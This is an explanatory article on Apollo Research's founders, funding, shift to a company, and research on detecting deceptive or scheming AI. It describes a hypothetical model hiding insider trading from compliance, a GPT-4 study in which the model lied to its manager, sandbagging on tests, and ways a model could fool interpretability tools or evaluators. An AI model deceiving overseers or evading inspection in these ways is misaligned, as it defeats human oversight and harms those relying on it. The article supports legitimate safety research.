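# Apollo Research: its founders and early leadership

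## Who founded Apollo Research and who led what

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation in London. It tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, for signs that they only appear to share the aims their makers intended. Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on its website on 29 May 2023. A longer version went up the next day on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and named eight starting members. Three of them still work at Apollo in late 2026.

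Apollo set out to detect a failure called deceptive alignment. A model is aligned when it pursues the aims that its developers and users intend. A deceptively aligned model appears to do this while hiding that it pursues different aims. Suppose a bank trains a model to trade shares profitably and within the law, but the training leaves it with a simpler aim, profit. While the compliance department checks every trade, the model follows the rules, because a model that breaks them gets retrained or switched off and then earns nothing. When it works out that nobody is checking, it buys on an inside tip and writes an innocent explanation in the log. The problem is hard because, until then, the model's record looks just like an honest model's.

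Since 2024, Apollo's usual word has been "scheming". Balesni, one of the eight, describes it as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding true capabilities and objectives. A scheming model might therefore also do badly on purpose when someone tests how well it can hack.

One way to catch the bank's model is an evaluation, or eval, a designed test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers could simulate a trading desk, plant a tip, have a simulated manager demand better results, and count how often the model acts on the tip and lies about it. Apollo built a very similar scenario in its first year, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could deceive its users without being told to. Lying under pressure is less than deceptive alignment, because it doesn't require a lasting hidden aim. An eval can fail, though, if the model has enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge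 of what it is and the situation it is in, to recognise the test and behave well during it.

Interpretability research tries to get around this by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher would look inside the trading model for signs of the belief that nobody is watching. That requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values the network computes as it runs) as well as its answers. Apollo planned to do both kinds of work from the start, and it chose and divided its people accordingly.

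### The launch list

In the forum post, Apollo Research listed Marius Hobbhahn as director and chief executive, Lee Sharkey as vice president and lead for research and strategy, and Chris Akin as chief operating officer. Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni were research scientists, and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Jérémy Scheurer, another research scientist, was due to join a few months later. Beren Millidge was also listed, but his name is now crossed out, with a note that he "left on good terms to pursue a different opportunity".

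According to his online CV, Hobbhahn studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning at Tübingen, and in 2020 began a PhD there on making Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable. Bayesian methods let a model estimate how uncertain its predictions are. His CV from his first months as chief executive lists the thesis as still in progress. He had moved into AI safety alongside the PhD. From June 2022 to April 2023 he was a part-time research fellow at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and he co-wrote its paper on how the computing power used in machine learning has grown. He also worked on deceptive alignment under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as a scholar in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

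In July 2022, grantmakers then working as the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Marius Hobbhahn a stipend of $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD. On the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, they cite his Alignment Forum posts as a good track record and count the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes.

Millidge, Sharkey and Braun all came from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Millidge's CV lists a doctorate at Edinburgh and a postdoctoral post in computational neuroscience at Oxford, followed by eight months as Conjecture's head of research, managing four researchers and two interns. Sharkey and Braun were research engineers there. Braun had earlier built logic-based AI systems for the card game bridge at NukkAI, according to *About me*. In December 2022 the three published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a method for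 separating a neural network's tangled internal activity into parts that a person may be able to interpret.

Sharkey, Apollo's first head of interpretability, had already catalogued ways a model could defeat the tools he was building. His MATS profile mentions two earlier pieces of research, one on systems that learn the wrong goal in training and one titled "Circumventing interpretability: How to defeat mind-readers". In a forum comment, he described some of the possible tricks. For instance, a misaligned AI might delete its dangerous internal representations while nobody is inspecting it, so that it looks safe when the inspectors return, and schedule a time to relearn them.

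Bushnaq held a PhD in physics. Balesni, like Hobbhahn, had been a MATS scholar. He worked with the researcher Owain Evans during the programme and helped discover the "Reversal Curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Scheurer had a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zurich. According to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI, he worked there with Ethan Perez on aligning language models to human preferences, and was then a visiting researcher at New York University.

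Unlike the others, Akin had a career outside research. Foresight Institute's *Chris Akin* biography describes fifteen years of building up operations and commercial teams, in work ranging from consumer brands in East Africa to advising Fortune 500 companies. At Apollo he runs legal, finance, hiring and commercial work.

### Who counts as a co-founder

Secondary accounts disagree about who founded Apollo, and the primary pages don't fully match either. Apollo Research's *Our Team* page, from about 2024, lists only Hobbhahn and Sharkey as co-founders. Millidge says he was also "one of four cofounders" from May to July 2023, and that he helped with the first fundraising, setting up the organization, choosing its direction and hiring the initial team. He had left long before Apollo put up that team page, so his absence from it isn't evidence against his claim. The claim is also consistent with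 the launch list, where his name comes second.

Millidge does not name the fourth co-founder. Akin is the most plausible candidate, since his name follows those of Hobbhahn, Millidge and Sharkey on the launch list and he was part of the leadership that first summer. But Apollo's team pages have only ever listed him as chief operating officer, and his Foresight biography doesn't call him a co-founder. Braun and Balesni each use the phrase "founding member", which could describe anyone who was there at the launch. Only Hobbhahn, Sharkey and Millidge are identified as co-founders on Apollo's pages or their own.

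### Roles and growth in the first year

Apollo Research started with eight people. In the launch post, the founders called the team "unusually large" but expected it to work because many of them had worked together before and all agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. The Conjecture group, at least, had worked together. The founders also thought it wise to consolidate for a few months before growing further.

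By 4 August Apollo Research was hiring, and its job post described who did what. Balesni and Scheurer led evaluations, with guidance from Hobbhahn. Bushnaq and Braun led interpretability, with guidance from Sharkey, whose title had by then changed to chief strategy officer. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir had joined full-time to start a small policy team, with a part-time colleague to follow. Hobbhahn, Sharkey and Akin made up the leadership, and the founders described the hierarchy as relatively flat. They hoped to make two to four offers for evaluations and one to three for interpretability, with most new hires starting between September and November.

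Some potential donors worried that this was too fast. On the funding site Manifund, Apollo Research replied that slow growth was the bigger risk in its case. It said its work was limited by the number of experiments it could run, not by a lack of ideas. The team already worked well together, several members had supervised people before, and good candidates were looking for jobs. The founders also expected many evaluation companies with no interest in catastrophic risk to appear, and wanted organisations that did care about it to be among the leaders. Finally, they argued that growing too fast is easier to correct than growing too slowly, because a group can skip its next hiring round, but a new round takes about three months from advertisement to first day.

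The argument from asymmetry is good but incomplete. Skipping a hiring round does not shrink the payroll, and Apollo then had about a year of funding at its existing staff size.

The founders forecast that Apollo would have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if the funds came in, and it reached the bottom of that range. In its review of the first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time-equivalent staff in about eight months. The team page from around that time lists fifteen people, including all seven who were left on the launch list. Apollo called the pace ambitious but said new employees were typically ready to contribute to core projects within a week or two. The founders seem to have been right that Apollo could absorb people that quickly.

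They were less happy with how they had arranged outside criticism. For the first nine months they talked to experts regularly but only informally. "We should have had official advisors earlier", they wrote in their review, because a clearly defined role would have brought better and more detailed feedback. They had also kept the interpretability work private for six months out of concern about speeding up AI capabilities, which cut off another source of criticism. They also described some of the early projects as perhaps too broad in scope. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that only the number of experiments held Apollo back. Apollo was evidently also short of judgement about which experiments to run and at what size, which hiring more staff would not fix by itself.

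By April 2024 Apollo had three official advisers whom it met regularly: Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher; Owain Evans, Balesni's former mentor; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. Evans is on Apollo's board of advisors as of 2026, and Apollo named Kokotajlo to its board of directors in January of that year (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Where the early leaders went

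Millidge was the first to leave, within about two months, to start Zyphra, an AI company. He still leads its technical teams.

Sharkey's departure mattered more for the organisation. Hobbhahn, Sharkey, Akin and Charlotte Stix, the head of AI governance, signed Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) in December 2024. Sharkey was still both interpretability lead and chief strategy officer, and the four wrote that they wanted Apollo to become the organisation that improves and stress-tests interpretability methods from outside the frontier AI companies. He had left by 3 June 2025, when Daniel Filan introduced him in episode *41* of the podcast AXRP (2025) as a researcher at Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. Sharkey confirms the move on his forum profile, which reads "Goodfire (London). Formerly cofounded Apollo Research."

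Goodfire is an interpretability company. McGrath, Apollo's adviser, had co-founded it in June 2024 and became its chief scientist, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. Bushnaq works there too. On MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* page, Sharkey says his team developed the method it now works on, which splits a network's parameters into simpler components, at Goodfire "and previously Apollo Research".

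Braun's personal website still says he is lead engineer at Apollo, but Apollo's *About* page no longer lists him or Ní Ghuidhir among the staff. Balesni stayed longer than most. In October 2025, Apollo's job advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* named him first among eleven members of the evaluations team, which Hobbhahn managed. A similar advertisement from early 2026 left him out, and he now lists Apollo among his past positions.

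Nobody has taken over the title of chief strategy officer. The three chief officers are now Hobbhahn, still chief executive, Akin, still chief operating officer, and Stix, chief governance officer. Stix and Alexander Meinke, both newcomers, were on the team page by about 2024. Stix led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Meinke, listed on that page as a research scientist, was coordinating the evaluations team's research by early 2026.

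Apollo had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe by mid-2026, according to another of its job advertisements, and had begun to staff an office in San Francisco. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three teams, which work on scheming research, monitoring AI agents and governance. Interpretability no longer has a separate team. Of the four people who led the two research arms in August 2023, only Scheurer remains on the staff.

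## The founding research plan and its first results

The founders' research plan starts from the claim, made in Apollo Research's launch post, that deceptive alignment is a step in many of the worst scenarios involving AI. The reasoning is presumably that people would correct or withdraw an openly misaligned model, so one that does great damage has probably hidden its aims first.

If that is right, a good test for deception could help researchers learn whether an alignment method had worked or the model had only learned to appear aligned. It could also give AI companies evidence about a model before they release it, and give lawmakers concrete failures to point to.

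The founders expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every purely behavioural evaluation, and that auditors would therefore eventually need some white-box access. But they thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the best models, so they split the work. One arm would test behaviour straight away while the other did basic research on model internals. Apollo would later combine the two in a single suite of tests.

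The plan's weak point is that it works only if interpretability matures before models can fool the behavioural tests, and the founders did not estimate when either would happen. They promised that if their best tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, they would make that widely known and argue against building and deploying such models.

They hoped to have an effect in four ways. Their research could help academics and other labs even if no company gave Apollo access to a frontier model. Audits could reveal to a company that its model was, or could become, strategically deceptive. Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities could shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their models are safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. Apollo could also offer technical expertise to the people drafting guidelines and laws.

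They wrote that none of this would produce safe AI by itself, because somebody would still have to work out how to align a model. At best, good auditing could turn a problem that people must solve on the first attempt into one that allows many attempts.

In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, was already testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It covered a broad range, including whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources or seek power, and used mostly behavioural tests. Apollo planned to concentrate on deception and what it requires, and to use fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and interpretability from the start. The founders called their approach "narrow and deep" and considered it complementary to ARC Evals' work. They added that a second, somewhat independent team would be worth having even if it did nothing differently.

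### Testing for the parts of deception

The evaluations arm began by breaking deception into parts it could measure separately. The launch post gives three examples: having goals, instrumental reasoning (working out which steps serve a goal) and situational awareness. The trading model that behaves while the compliance department is watching needs a goal of profit beyond the current trade, the reasoning that obeying now protects later profit, and awareness that it is a model under inspection. By August 2023, Apollo Research's list was slightly different and included situational awareness, stable long-term preferences and particular kinds of generalisation. The team planned to track how these grew as models became more capable.

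The founders compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for an atomic bomb but can't build one. An inspector can measure uranium without anyone assembling a weapon, and can warn people while there is still time to act.

The analogy also shows a limit of the method. Finding that a model lacks something deception requires is reassuring, but if the model has everything required, the tests show that it could deceive but not whether it would. In December 2024, after its experiments on scheming that year, Apollo concluded that a general argument from inability no longer applied to frontier models. It recommended that developers monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models instead.

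### The insider-trading demonstration

Apollo's best-known early result came from testing deception directly rather than testing the parts separately. The founders had said they would consider such direct tests in carefully controlled settings. Apollo prepared this one for the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

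The researchers gave GPT-4 the role of an autonomous trading agent in a simulated firm, where it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. They put it under pressure to perform, then gave it an insider tip about a lucrative trade. GPT-4 acted on the tip and consistently hid the real reason for the trade when reporting to its manager. Nobody had told it to deceive or trained it to do so, and OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest.

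The three also briefly tested how much the behaviour depended on the details of the setup. They removed the scratchpad in which the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and rewrote its instructions to discourage the misconduct. In other versions they changed the amount of pressure or the apparent risk of getting caught.

The result is a good existence proof that language models can deceive people without being asked to, which a sceptic could previously have denied. But the researchers designed the situation to be tempting, so how often GPT-4 misbehaved is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The experiment also does not settle why the model lied. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text about traders who cover their tracks, and it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The reason matters to anyone looking for deceptive alignment, though hardly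 to a bank that has handed its trading desk to the model.

The demonstration got the attention the founders wanted. In its review of its first year, Apollo Research listed coverage by the BBC and Bloomberg and references in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's statement for a US Senate forum and a speech by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It is less clear whether the demonstration shifted the burden of proof, since being cited by a regulator does not mean that developers have to prove their models safe.

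### Two bets on reading a network

The interpretability arm had the more basic problem of finding the right units for describing what goes on inside a network. A language model holds a list of numbers at each layer. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A single number, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons inconvenient units.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. With two neurons, for example, a network can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The features interfere with each other when several are active together, but this does little harm if it happens rarely.

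A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a small second network that turns the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction in a learned "dictionary". If this works, a person can look at the texts that activate an entry and say what it represents.

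Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, pointed out that the usual training aims at the wrong thing. Write *a* for the activations, SAE(*a*) for the rebuilt version and Enc(*a*) for the long list. The standard method minimises

‖*a* − SAE(*a*)‖² + φ‖Enc(*a*)‖₁

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second, weighted by φ, penalises using many entries. An autoencoder trained like this can spend much of its dictionary on patterns that are prominent in the activations but make no difference to what the model goes on to predict. Braun and colleagues replaced the first term:

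KL(*ŷ*, *y*) + φ‖Enc(*a*)‖₁

Here *y* is the model's normal prediction, *ŷ* is its prediction using the rebuilt activations, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart the two are. The autoencoder now has to preserve whatever the model uses.

There is a catch. The rest of the network might arrive at the same prediction by a different route, in which case the features would not explain the original model. This seems to have happened. Activations in later layers drifted far from their normal values, and two training runs from different random starting points produced quite different features. The team therefore tried a third version, with an added penalty for drifting in the later layers. These are its results for three autoencoders at the same layer of GPT-2 small, chosen for their similar effect on the model's predictions:

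| Training | Features active at a time | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | about 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | about 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.8 | about 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third version needed about half as many active features as the standard one and did slightly less damage to the predictions. Different training runs also found similar features again. The third version's features were at least as easy to interpret, according to an automated score that Braun and colleagues call imperfect. Training the new autoencoders took two to three and a half times as long. The work improved a tool but was still a long way from an audit, because the experiments used GPT-2 small, which was already five years old, and did not look for deception.

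Apollo's other line of research took the opposite approach. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler possibility that a network has no more features than dimensions, but that the features don't line up with the neurons. If so, researchers would only need to find the right set of axes, rather than build a huge dictionary.

Their method first discards directions in which the activations hardly vary. It then works backwards from the output, measuring how strongly each direction in a layer influences the next layer. It removes directions with no influence and aligns the remaining axes with the strongest influences. The team could then draw the network as a graph of features and the connections between them. They hoped this graph would divide into modules, each with an identifiable function.

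The method showed encouraging signs on small networks. In a simple image classifier, it found a single direction at each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Principal component analysis, the standard technique the researchers compared it with, spread the distinction over several directions. To check their interpretation, they set each image's value on that single direction to the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, as expected if the direction represents the difference between animals and vehicles.

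The method mostly failed on GPT-2 small. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined made little sense, and the results were about the same as with the standard technique. They found no clear modules. They suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption.

Apollo called the results "mostly negative". In its first-year review, it said the team had tried to scale up to large models before it was sure enough about the toy ones. The team had also tried to develop a whole framework and an accompanying technique in about nine months, which made the individual pieces hard to verify. This account is compatible with the paper's different explanation, since a false assumption would explain why the method failed and the rush would explain why it took so long to find out. Yet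 the launch post had said the interpretability arm's main priority was to scale up its experiments in order to "fail fast".

By December 2024 Apollo Research was citing practical and theoretical limits to dictionary learning, and noted that finding a feature does not reveal how the network's parameters compute it. Sharkey's team had moved on to parameter decomposition, the method it later took to Goodfire, and was testing it on toy models. A separate project used existing white-box methods to look for deception directly. Apollo initially concluded that such probes could serve as one of several layers of defence but were not reliable enough on their own.

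### Whether the research is itself dangerous

Critics worry that a team studying deceptive models might accidentally create one or publish instructions that help someone else do so. The founders considered this plausible, but argued in the launch post that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause the harms they feared, so what they could learn was worth the risk for now. They said they would keep reassessing the risk, run experiments in controlled settings and, where possible, test narrower and less dangerous parts of deception.

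This is a reasonable answer to the worry about accidents, but only while the models are weak. It does less to address the worry about instructions, because a controlled setting offers no protection once the method is published. For that worry, the founders relied on choosing carefully what to publish.

During the first year, the evaluations team set out to show, from start to finish, how ordinary training for good outcomes could make a model deceptively aligned. The team was deliberately trying to create the kind of model that critics feared it would create by accident. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. The project proved much bigger than expected, and Apollo Research cut it down drastically, citing the size of the task rather than the danger.

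The founders kept their interpretability work secret for six months because they feared it could speed up AI capabilities. The loss of feedback was a bigger drawback than they had anticipated. A year in, they were still unsure whether secrecy had been the right decision given what they knew at the time. In hindsight, keeping the Local Interaction Basis secret had little benefit, because a method that doesn't work on language models is unlikely to advance them. Earlier criticism might have revealed this flaw sooner. Apollo began sharing its work earlier and reported in December 2024 that this had helped.

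### From evaluations to a "Science of Scheming"

Apollo Research did carry out the audits, at least in the form of tests before release, and lists a series of them on its *Scheming research* page. In December 2025, for example, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and judged the model unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming.

The founders' prediction about behavioural tests was also starting to come true. In March 2026, Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though this is not yet the situation the founders described, in which a model can fool every test. In May, Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* used the same problem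 to argue for the access the founders had wanted from the beginning. By then Apollo no longer had a separate interpretability team, so the two arms had not come together as the founders had planned.

In its May update, Apollo Research also announced that its first priority would now be what it calls the "Science of Scheming", with evaluations second. Its main reason was that testing today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo now wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train those preferences away will fail. To find out, it studies how behaviour changes as developers scale up training, especially reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks. It still uses evaluations as a source of hypotheses and examples.

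The 2023 plan was to catch a deceptive model before anyone released it, whereas under the new agenda Apollo is trying to predict which ways of training will produce one. This still fits the founders' concern with deception, but it requires evidence from inside the training process, which outsiders seldom see.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this is too late, partly because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. In September 2026 leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo welcomed this, but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*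 (2026) that the promise might achieve little if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings.

Apollo Research announced the first trial on 16 November in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens while OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

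For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), relevant training data, records from its monitoring systems, and conversations with its researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes these terms and the publication rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding that rests on what employees said only if it has OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

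In some ways this goes beyond what the founders asked for in 2023. They wanted to see inside the model, and Apollo is now also supposed to see how the model is made. But another assessor will do the interpretability half of their plan. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the other assessors, and Goodfire, where Sharkey and Bushnaq now work, will analyse the models' internals.

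The extent of Apollo's access is disputed. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In early December, Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to say much about internal use or about models in general, though the agreement allows it to publish a list of the questions it could not assess.

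## How Apollo was funded and structured

Apollo began under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with charitable status in the United States. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that legally houses a new project and, usually for a fee, receives donations for it before it has a charity of its own. In its launch post, Apollo said it planned to leave the sponsorship after 6 to 12 months.

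Apollo Research took more than two and a half years to leave its sponsor. In late 2024 a separate body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained non-profit status in the US, and Apollo Research expected to leave the sponsor the next quarter, which would save money and give it more autonomy. It didn't announce the departure until January 2026, and by then it was leaving to become a company.

### The 2023 budget

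Apollo's largest early grant was $1,535,480 for startup costs, which Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* dates to June 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, is now called Coefficient Giving. In July, Apollo applied for more money on Manifund, where people request grants publicly and "regrantors" give away budgets that donors have entrusted to them. Apollo's application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, discloses other funding of about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from a few smaller funders.

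The $500,000 consisted of "speculation grants", which the fund pays out before its main round ends. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later listed these grants as $490,000, along with two further amounts for Apollo, for a total of $882,500. All of it came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Apollo asked for about $600,000 on Manifund to hire three more researchers or engineers, and got about half. Tristan Hume gave $200,000 and Evan Hubinger, Hobbhahn's former mentor, gave $100,000. According to Manifund's ledger, the first payment was $310,249, and small later gifts raised the total to $339,409.

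| Source of 2023 funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| Tallinn, speculation grants | $490,000 |
| Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $277,169 |
| Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing .Com | $115,331 |
| Manifund, first payment | $310,249 |
| **Total of the above** | **$2,728,229** |
| Other funders | under $200,000 |

In July, before the Manifund donations and the rest of Tallinn's money, Apollo had raised about $2.2 million. It estimated that a technical employee cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa and computing, and used $200,000 for its own calculations. At that rate, $2.2 million would have supported its seven-person team for about 19 months, but Apollo told donors it had enough for roughly one year with the current team. It had set some funds aside for new hires, which probably explains part of the difference.

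Apollo gave several estimates of how much money it needed or could use. At launch it reported a gap of $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's grant was larger than that, so it closed the gap within weeks unless the founders had already counted on it. The founders also said they could use an additional $4–6 million, which they increased to $7–10 million after revising their hiring plans in early June. In July they estimated that they could productively spend $5–7 million in the first year, enough for 25 to 35 person-years, and $10–20 million in the second. Apollo raised a little over half of the $5 million at the low end of the first-year estimate.

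Apollo raised about as much money as its actual growth required. A team that grows steadily from 7 to 15 people averages 11, which costs $2.2 million a year by Apollo's own estimate. The founders may still have been right about how much they could use, because money was one of the limits on their hiring.

Apollo argued that its budget was small for the field. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind also paid 2 to 10 times as much as Apollo, which hoped to narrow the gap to between 1.5 and 5 times. It cited pay of £250,000 to £420,000, before equity, for a software engineer at Anthropic in London. At £250,000 each, $2.2 million would have covered about seven salaries for a year, with nothing left for other expenses.

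### What the donors worried about

The Manifund donors were enthusiastic but publicly raised several objections. Besides the worry about fast growth, Hubinger feared that a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models and might draw people away from safety teams inside the large companies, where access was easier. Apollo did get access, and tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, but it still depends on the companies that grant that access.

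Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, thought Apollo expensive per person compared with other projects on the site. Apollo Research replied that independent researchers usually leave computing, pensions, insurance, travel and office space out of their applications, and that many technical jobs at safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area start at more than $200,000 in salary alone. This is a fair point about how costs are counted, but it doesn't show that one Apollo researcher is worth more than two independent ones. Abramovitch already believed something like that, and said he would much rather fund people inside Apollo.

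He also wondered why the big institutions hadn't paid for everything. His best guess was that they feared seeding another "AI accelerator", an organisation that tries to make AI safer but ends up speeding it up. Apollo replied that it trained no models, so becoming one would take a lot of effort, and that it had a policy of withholding dangerous results. But an organisation can also speed up AI by making other people's models more useful, and a commenter raised this concern in 2026, when Apollo was building a tool to monitor AI agents. Hobbhahn conceded that good monitors could make commercial AI more capable and effective, but thought them very unlikely to advance the frontier, given how many people at the AI companies work on that full-time.

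Austin Chen of Manifund asked whether Apollo needed the site's money at all, since everyone seemed keen to fund it. Apollo said the enthusiasm was part of the problem. Several funders had assumed somebody else would fill the gap, or had given less because they expected others to give more.

Abramovitch saw a different coordination problem. He worried that Apollo, which naturally wanted to raise as much as it could, would spend too much time fundraising. In its first-year review, Apollo wrote that fundraising had taken much more of its leaders' attention than expected, at the expense of their other work. It also lost candidates to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations. By then it had received donations from seven sources and won two commercial contracts.

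Apollo Research received another large grant in 2024, when Open Philanthropy gave it $2,178,700 for general support. This would fund about 11 person-years at the 2023 rate, or just under nine months for a staff of 15. Apollo aimed never to have less than six months of funding in hand, and in December 2024 it reported an average of nine. It still lacked the recurring commitments of at least a million dollars that it wanted from philanthropists, and it called fundraising the one challenge from its first year that it had been unable to resolve. Overspending was not the cause, since Apollo kept close to its budget.

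### From charity project to company

In 2023 Apollo Research wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all its costs, to keep its financial incentives in line with safety. It could imagine selling audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or interpretability tools, but warned that trying to maximise profit from them "introduces obvious perverse incentives". It didn't say what these were, but the obvious one is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client.

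The founders left open the possibility of making Apollo a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The decision would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that both sold and increased safety. If they did this, they promised to legally ensure that Apollo had no obligation to maximise profit, and to choose investors who shared its safety goals.

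Apollo Research was leaning towards becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) sooner than its launch post suggests. By July 2023, it had stated in its Manifund application that it planned to make the change within a year, to grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. Abramovitch said he would prefer a non-profit but donated anyway. When Apollo announced the change on 20 January 2026, it correctly said it had been open about the possibility since 2023.

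The main reason was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and Apollo thought a non-profit would find it hard to keep up. It also expected safety for frontier AI to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. Apollo set up a separate product team, while philanthropy would continue to fund part of its governance and research work. Its product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents. According to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher processes trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a month for start-ups and multinational companies.

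In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) made the argument at greater length in a personal capacity. He thinks some tools can be profitable and also make much more capable future systems safer, because those systems will probably resemble today's. Selling such tools also provides data about real failures that a research group would struggle to get otherwise. He expects automated safety research to cost $10–100 million in computing in 2026 or 2027, and thinks investors generally move faster than philanthropists. If safety becomes a big industry, he wants people who care about extreme risks to run the leading companies.

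Apollo's leaders had spent so much time asking for donations that the case for trying something else was strong. But Hobbhahn himself says his argument depends on whether what Apollo learns from its customers carries over to the systems it really worries about. If too little does, the product is a distraction. He thought monitoring was the most promising candidate but admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

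He also described how a company like his could go wrong. It might start by selling safety evaluations to AI companies, find that they pay more for capability tests, and shift to those instead. Or it might find the AI companies too small a market and turn to ordinary business customers, with no clear reason to think the work still helps with advanced AI. He worried about motivated reasoning, because someone can defend almost any such choice by arguing that the extra profit will pay for more safety later. One commenter made roughly that argument in reply, suggesting that founders build whatever sells and return to safety once they have more capital.

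Watcher's customers now include the ordinary businesses in Hobbhahn's second warning. This doesn't prove drift, because he had given a reason beforehand to think monitoring would carry over. Apollo also made the science of scheming, which has no obvious mass market, its first research priority in May 2026. A clearer sign of drift would be the research losing its share of people and money as Watcher grows.

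### How the 2023 safeguards held up

The founders kept their promise about profit, at least on paper, because a PBC has a purpose besides shareholder returns. But the legal form mostly just allows directors to put the mission first. Whether they do depends on who they are and who can replace them.

Apollo responded by designating the third seat on its board as a "mission seat", along with the sixth once the board grows that large. The board had three seats when Apollo announced the change. Holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission above other considerations. The first holder is Kokotajlo, one of Apollo's early advisers.

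This is a modest safeguard, because the other directors could outvote the mission directors, who hold one of three votes now and would hold two of six later. Apollo did not mention a veto or say who appoints the mission directors and who can remove them. Kokotajlo could still object, or resign publicly, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust. Apollo said it was working on further mechanisms.

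The promise about investors is harder to check. The venture capital firm 50Y led a seed round, with other investors including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo says its investors understand and support its mission. It also says the round was oversubscribed, which suggests it had some choice of investors. It did not announce how much it raised or what share of the company the investors received.

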